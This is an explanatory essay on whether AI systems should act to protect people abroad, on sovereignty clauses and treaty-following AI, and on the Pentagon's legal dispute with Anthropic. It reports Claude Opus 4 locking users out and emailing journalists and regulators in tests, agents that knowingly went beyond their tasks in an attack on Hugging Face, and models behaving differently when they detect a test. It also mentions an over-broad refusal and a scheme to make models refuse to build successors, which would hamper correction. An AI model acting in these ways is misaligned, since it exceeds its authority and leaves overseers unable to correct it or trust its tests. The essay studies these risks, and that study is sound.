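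Whether an alarm justifies acting depends on the act. With 101 false alarms for each true one, an act is worthwhile only if the good it does in the true case outweighs the harm it does in the 101 false ones. If the act works only one time in ten, the good from each success must outweigh the harm from 1,010 false alarms. A private warning could easily meet this standard, since a mistaken one might worry someone for an evening. Deleting government records almost certainly wouldn't, because people need those records to get pensions and medical care.

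Calling the police made sense in Canada, but in the ministry's country the police may want the list themselves. A developer that reports abuse needs to know which outside bodies it can trust in each country. It also has to read enough conversations to find the abuse, and a government looking for dissidents would value the same monitoring system. Strict limits on who can search the system are as important as its accuracy.

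### Models' judgement in crises

There is little direct evidence on how well models would decide when to protect people, but researchers have tested their advice on related foreign policy questions. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, military and humanitarian intervention, international cooperation and alliances.

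Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models also treated countries differently, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom.

The models may have learned this from history books, since American and British governments have often intervened abroad and written a lot about it. Some difference in the advice could be reasonable, because a country with more aircraft and allies is more likely to succeed. But the danger to a group of villagers doesn't depend on which government asks for advice. A model that advises the American government to rescue them and the Chinese government to wait, given the same facts, may be repeating what those governments usually do.

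Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also used fixed options, and Khan and colleagues found that the choice of options can create apparent preferences between countries.

A newer simulation gives little reason to trust models with more authority. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model accommodated its opponent or surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but much more aggressive under a deadline.

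Payne's countries were fictional, so the study can't show whether models favour real ones. A game with winners and losers may also encourage aggression, and because no humans played the same games, it is hard to tell how much worse the models were than people. The effect of deadlines is still worrying, because a model that believed a massacre was hours away would be under the same kind of time pressure.

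In May 2025, Anthropic tested something close to protective intervention. It gave Claude Opus 4 fictional evidence of serious wrongdoing by users, access to computer tools and an instruction to take initiative. The model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one test it reported a drug company's apparent fraud to regulators. Anthropic warned that a model might do the same when a real user had given it incomplete or misleading information.

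A better test would give a model both real and forged evidence of atrocities and let it choose among the six acts. Researchers could then count the people it failed to protect and the people it wrongly accused.

### Applying the six criteria

The 2001 commission on intervention wrote its six criteria for military force, so they are stricter than necessary for a refusal or a warning. They are more useful for judging the other acts.

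| Act | Just cause | Right intention | Last resort | Proportional means | Reasonable prospects | Right authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Serious abuse | Seldom in doubt | Not needed | Affects only the abusive task | Good, unless another tool can do the task | Developer or model |
| Warn | Credible danger to someone | Seldom in doubt | Not needed | Yes, if private | Good if the person can still get away | Developer; model within the conversation |
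| Keep service available | Blackout or ban that endangers people | Doubtful if the company mainly wants customers | After appeals, if there is time | Depends on the risk to users | Mixed, because of jamming and arrests | Developer's leaders, with outside review |
| Report | Strong evidence of grave crimes | Usually clear | After internal checks | Yes, if it shares only the necessary data | Depends on who receives it | Developer, after human review |
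| Withdraw service | Government uses the service for grave abuse | Doubtful if politics or money is involved | After a warning, unless lives are at risk | Yes, if limited to the unit responsible | Weak if another supplier steps in | Developer, under published rules |
| Act inside systems | Mass killing, under way or imminent | Hard for outsiders to check | After everything else | Hard to contain | Very uncertain | A state or international body with a legal mandate |

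The developer has no authority to carry out the sixth act, even when the cause is clearly just. If a government directed the developer to act, that government would be responsible for a breach of sovereignty, at least in the African Union's view. If no government did, the developer would probably be committing a crime. The developer also cannot easily tell what else depends on the ministry's register.

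A model meets the criterion of right authority only when it refuses a task or warns its own user. In both cases it is deciding what to do or say in a task someone gave it. Reporting and acting inside systems would need powers nobody has given it.

### Wider protection or accountable humans

Human institutions have often failed the people they were supposed to protect, as the Security Council did in Rwanda and Myanmar. A model working inside a ministry might find a list of intended victims days before any diplomat heard of it, and acting on it in that time could save thousands of lives. Requiring human control can also leave the people planning the killings in charge.

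Supporters of wider action can add that detectors will improve. A model with access to satellite images, official orders and witnesses' messages could be much more reliable, and raise fewer false alarms, than one that reads a single request. On this view, a permanent ban on protective action by AI would be a mistake, and Anthropic is right to present its ban on unauthorised reporting as a judgement about present conditions.

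One reason to leave these decisions to humans, even if they judge badly, is that they can be held accountable. If an official wrongly accuses a minister of genocide, a court can question the official, and others can learn from the mistake. Nobody can hold a model responsible in the same way. If models act on evidence of atrocities, governments also have a reason to forge it. One state could feed false documents to an AI agent in a rival's hospitals to trick it into doing damage.

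A developer also can't easily train a model to override people only when it is right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their tasks. Training a model to ignore limits for a good cause could make such behaviour more likely when the cause is bad or misunderstood. For current models, this argument is stronger than the case for wider action, because the cases in which they might harm people by mistake far outnumber those in which they could be sure they were right.

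But anyone who leaves the decision to accountable humans needs such people to exist, and a company's own staff are only partly accountable. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, by a member who has judged Meta's decisions for four years, praises Anthropic for setting out its hopes and fears but warns that naive idealism will almost certainly be shattered. Independent reviewers would be particularly useful when the abusive government is a major customer of the company.

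In the ministry's case, the model should refuse to list the addresses and say so openly. If a resident asks about the registration form, the model should warn her. The developer should have staff on call who can examine the request within hours, suspend access for the unit that made it, and send evidence to investigators they already know. Neither the model nor the developer should alter the register, even though a successful deletion might save lives, because they lack the authority to do so and have no reliable way to know that it would work.

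## Treaties and design commitments that bind AI systems to respect other states

A rule that a model should not tamper with a foreign ministry's records is only a promise by the model's developer, which can change the rule. Governments make similar promises to each other. A government that expects AI to give it decisive power over its rivals has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise. Its rivals know this, so they may not believe even a sincere promise.

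In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They consider a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a country get what it wants in every area of power indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, partly because rivals could still retaliate. But a rival that feared such an advantage might attack first, even if its fear was mistaken. Rivals might also fear AI systems that no government controls. For example, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

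### Why paying a cost in advance proves little

Suppose a leading country will soon have a decisive advantage, and its rival must choose now between attacking and waiting. Each side would lose 10 in a war. If the rival waits and the leader later overpowers it, the rival loses 100. An insincere leader would gain 50 from overpowering the rival, while a sincere one would gain nothing.

Without reassurance, the rival attacks and both kinds of leader end up at −10. The leader could instead show good faith by giving something up in advance, for instance by scrapping expensive weapons. The table shows what each kind of leader would end up with if this sacrifice persuaded the rival to wait.

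| Payment in advance | Sincere leader | Insincere leader |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 45 |
| 12 | −12 | 38 |
| 61 | −61 | −11 |

Both kinds of leader would pay 5 to avoid war. At 12, the sincere leader would rather fight, but the insincere one would still pay, and would do so up to 60. There is therefore no payment that only a sincere leader would make, so the rival learns nothing from seeing one. Patell and Guest prove this for their general model. They find the same problem with costs that a country pays in instalments, because the country owes the instalments whatever it does later.

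A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better. If the penalty for overpowering the rival were 60, an insincere leader would end up at −10 by doing so and at 0 by keeping its word. A sincere leader would lose nothing. The rival still couldn't tell which kind of leader it faced, but either kind would keep its promise.

Making the penalty large enough is difficult. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI makes the leader much richer and stronger, its gain from aggression might rise from 50 to 500, and a penalty of 60 would no longer deter it. Other countries might also lose the power to impose the penalty. The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

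One speculative remedy is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. An American government with powerful AI might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

The type shift problem is that even a sincere leader may change its mind or lose office. In the example, the rival loses 10 if it attacks and 100 if it is overpowered, so it will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that a sincere leader will turn aggressive. A single election could raise the chance above 10%.

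In the example so far, the leader is certain to get its advantage, but a real rival would have doubts. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 60% chance that the leader would then use it. The combined chance of disaster is 21.6%, which gives an expected loss of 21.6, and the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers only the last probability to 25%, the expected loss falls to 9 and the rival waits.

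The numbers are invented, but they show why Patell and Guest think imperfect measures are worth trying. A government can leave its rival with some doubts as long as the rival thinks waiting is safer than war.

### Writing sovereignty into model specifications

Patell and Guest propose writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications. Developers would then train their models to refuse to help overpower another country. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter, and it made the same promise to China in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972.

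The clause would signal American intentions even if officials could get around it. The government could strengthen it by changing it only through a public procedure, auditing any model from which someone removed it, and giving very few people access to such models. An administration then couldn't drop the clause without others knowing.

A bare instruction to "respect sovereignty" could produce more refusals like DeepSeek-V3's over the Saudi flyer. A better clause would apply only when a model works for a state, and would specify whether entering a foreign computer without permission by itself breaches sovereignty, which governments dispute. Intelligence agencies would be unlikely to accept a clause that stopped them from spying, so a realistic one would probably cover sabotage, coercion and the use of force.

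Even a well-written clause would not guarantee compliance, because developers can't yet make models refuse reliably and users keep finding ways around the refusals. A little further training can also undo refusals, so a government could show inspectors a model that follows the clause and use a retrained copy in its operations.

A rival would also have to be sure that there were no other powerful models. That might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres. Even a model that refuses to plan an attack could help invent a material or manufacturing method that makes one possible. Banning all such research would prevent a lot of useful science.

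The clause would also have to survive when models help to build their successors. Developers could train each model to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the clause, and that successor would do the same. But people need to be able to correct a model's goals when training goes wrong, and this method is designed to make that harder. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. A permanent sovereignty clause could itself be badly chosen, since one with no exceptions would stop models from helping with a rescue that the Security Council had authorised.

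The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to add delay and witnesses than as a guarantee. Under American law, the president must normally notify the intelligence committees before starting a covert operation to influence politics abroad. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, and can sometimes delay telling Congress at all. Congress could add more delay and more witnesses by narrowing these exceptions, as Patell and Guest suggest.

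### Treaty-following AI

Americans can change a promise in an American document without other countries' consent. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose binding AI agents to a text that several states have agreed on instead. Their proposal builds on the idea of law-following AI, but their agents would have no legal duties of their own.

The states first negotiate a treaty and agree that their AI agents must follow it. Each state then trains or configures the agents it deploys to obey it. When an official gives an agent a task, the agent checks both the goal and its planned steps against the treaty. It refuses whatever would breach the treaty and otherwise carries out its instructions loyally.

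Maas and Olasunkanmi would interpret the existing articles on state responsibility so that the acts of a state's AI agent count as the state's own. They think making agents legal persons is unnecessary and possibly counterproductive.

The main attraction of a treaty requiring military AI agents to refuse forbidden tasks is that it might need less intrusive monitoring. To check an ordinary treaty on military AI, inspectors might have to see how each state used its agents, which could expose its secrets. If the agents refused forbidden tasks, inspectors could concentrate on how states had built them. Some companies already sell models on a similar basis. Scale AI, for example, has marketed its Defense Llama as trained on material that includes the laws of war, though that doesn't show that the model obeys them.

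The table compares two versions of a treaty clause on elections to show what the agents would have to decide. The broad version prohibits "interfering" in another party's elections, while the narrower one prohibits obstructing the vote or secretly posing as local voters.

| Instruction to a state's agent | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| Tell foreign voters the wrong polling day | Refuse | Refuse |
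| Run 5,000 accounts that pose as local voters | Refuse | Refuse |
| Draft a minister's signed criticism of a foreign candidate | Unclear | Write it |
| Draft a report for observers whom the host state invited | Unclear | Write it |
| Write 5,000 first-person complaints about bread prices, with no purpose given | Probably write them | Probably write them |

The narrow clause is clearer to apply and leaves governments free to comment openly on each other's politics. Neither clause deals well with the last instruction, because an official can hide the purpose of a task or divide it among several agents, none of which sees enough to recognise the operation. The treaty could require agents to ask about the purpose of large batches of posts, but the official could lie.

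Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss two ways to settle what the treaty means. Under the first, agents could apply the standard rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which call for reading a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. Lawyers who follow these rules still disagree, and agents built by different countries probably would too. Models already describe some governments differently depending on the language of the question.

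The states could instead write special rules of interpretation and set up a joint court or arbitration panel. In election disputes, it would have to rule within days, because a decision after the vote would come too late. The states could also agree on correct answers to several hundred sample instructions before the treaty took effect. That would settle many disputes early, though a state could train its agents to answer the samples correctly without following the underlying rule.

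Verification is the weakest part of the proposal. An inspector could give an agent the five instructions in the table and record its answers. But the inspector would also need proof that the state uses the same model in its operations, that nobody has retrained it since the test, and that the state has no other agents. Patell and Guest consider the technology for such checks relatively undeveloped, and secrecy makes them harder.

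Maas and Olasunkanmi limit their proposal to agents that states deploy, and leave private ones for later work. A government could therefore keep its own agents within the treaty and pay a marketing firm to run the fake voters. An election clause would have to cover contractors too, and even then the government could hire people to write the posts. The treaty would make huge-scale AI interference harder, but it could not ensure honest elections.

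### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can also try to restrain its own government through a contract, as Anthropic did with the US Department of Defense. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

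These limits did very little to protect other states' sovereignty. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular military operations. If the military used Claude in the raid on Caracas, as Axios' sources said, neither limit would have prevented that use as long as people controlled the weapons.

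Anthropic, the model's developer, also had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the department used the model, so it had to rely on the department's word.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. He said he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

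The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered by the law | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No, it acted in good faith | Yes, it trained restrictions into Claude |
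| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The cause was a contract dispute, not criticism |
| Result | Label cancelled, with a permanent injunction | Label upheld by two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, also held that the government had denied Anthropic the notice and hearing it was due, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains. The government had first justified the label by saying that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, but later abandoned that claim. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with the company.

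The appeals court had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the first law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the second law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

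On free speech, the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin relied on officials' words about the company's "arrogance". The appeals court noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

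The appeals ruling matters for sovereignty clauses because it covers restrictions that a developer trains into a model. If an American developer trained its model to refuse to interfere in foreign elections, and the Pentagon wanted help with such interference, the Pentagon could argue that the refusal was a supply chain risk, and the developer could lose the contract if it kept the clause.

A developer's limits therefore bind its government only while the government accepts them or can't find another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Congress could stop the Pentagon from avoiding a clause by changing suppliers if it required that clause in every model the government buys. A treaty could commit the United States to keeping it.

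The case isn't over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, though this ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

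### What existing agreements provide

No treaty in force requires AI agents to refuse orders that would violate another state's sovereignty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest thing to a general AI treaty. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day. Parties to the convention agree to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state can choose how to deal with other companies.

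The convention exempts most of what a rival state would worry about. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. The Pentagon's use of Claude would therefore fall outside the convention, and an intelligence agency would probably claim the security exemption for a covert election campaign. The parties report to each other on what they have done, and no special court hears complaints.

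UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has much wider support, since all 193 members at the time adopted it. It says governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, and that the use of data must respect international law and national sovereignty. But it isn't binding, and China supported it without giving up its extensive surveillance of its own people. The United States was not then a member.

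The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence on AI without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments and others together in Geneva in July 2026. Both are limited to non-military uses, and the Dialogue produces a summary by its chairs but creates no obligations. The panel could still help negotiators by giving them an impartial account of which verification methods work.

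### What governments say they want

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 puts sovereignty first, saying that AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' internal affairs, so a clause against election interference would fit it well. But a supplier that strictly obeyed local law would have to carry out any censorship the law required, and the initiative offers people little protection from their own government.

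The United States led a General Assembly resolution in March 2024 calling for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. But in September 2025 the Trump administration's representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration defends US sovereignty in such statements, while its 2025 AI Action Plan sets out to have other countries adopt American technology.

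The European Union bases its position on fundamental rights. Its AI Act bans some uses, including social scoring, and applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. European officials see this reach as protecting people in Europe, but some foreign governments see it as exporting European rules. The act exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it doesn't limit the EU in ways that would reassure a rival.

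Developing countries' positions vary. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy emphasises development, human rights, and local data and skills. In 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for UN-centred AI governance that respects sovereignty and gives poorer countries fair access. For many of these governments, the immediate threat to sovereignty is dependence on a few foreign companies. A treaty that only restrained the leading powers' weapons would do little to reduce that dependence, so these governments would probably want access to computing and training in return for joining.

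These positions overlap enough for governments to agree on general statements. In 2024 China supported an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. An election clause is harder to agree on because it would limit what a government may do in secret. China could accept the principle and still resist inspections, while the current American administration would probably object to any international body that interpreted the clause.

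### What an outsider can check today

Here an outsider means a foreign government, journalist or researcher without special access.

| Commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| A developer's specification includes a sovereignty clause | Yes, if the developer publishes it |
| A public model follows the clause | Partly, by testing it with many requests |
| A government's own model follows the clause | No, unless the government allows tests |
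| A government respects the limits in its contract | Seldom |
| A government has no hidden or retrained models | No |
| A state has ratified a treaty and passed laws to carry it out | Yes, from public records |

Researchers are best able to check public models. They can compare versions of a specification line by line, as thezvi did with OpenAI's, and test the model's behaviour, as the Oversight Board did with flyers and limericks. But a model that passes many tests may still fail on a request nobody tried, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

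Outsiders can test an exact copy of an open-weight model as the developer released it, but those tests don't show how a version that a government has trained further behaves. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not which models run inside it.

Outsiders know about the limits in Anthropic's Pentagon contract mainly because the two sides argued in public and then went to court. The court record shows the terms and that Anthropic could not monitor compliance, but not whether the Pentagon ever broke them.

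States that want stronger commitments could begin with AI agents whose work is not very secret, such as those that process customs declarations or visa applications. They could publish the specifications for these agents, record every change and let inspectors from the other state test them without warning. Intelligence agencies would probably be the last to agree to such inspections, although foreign governments have most reason to fear their AI agents.
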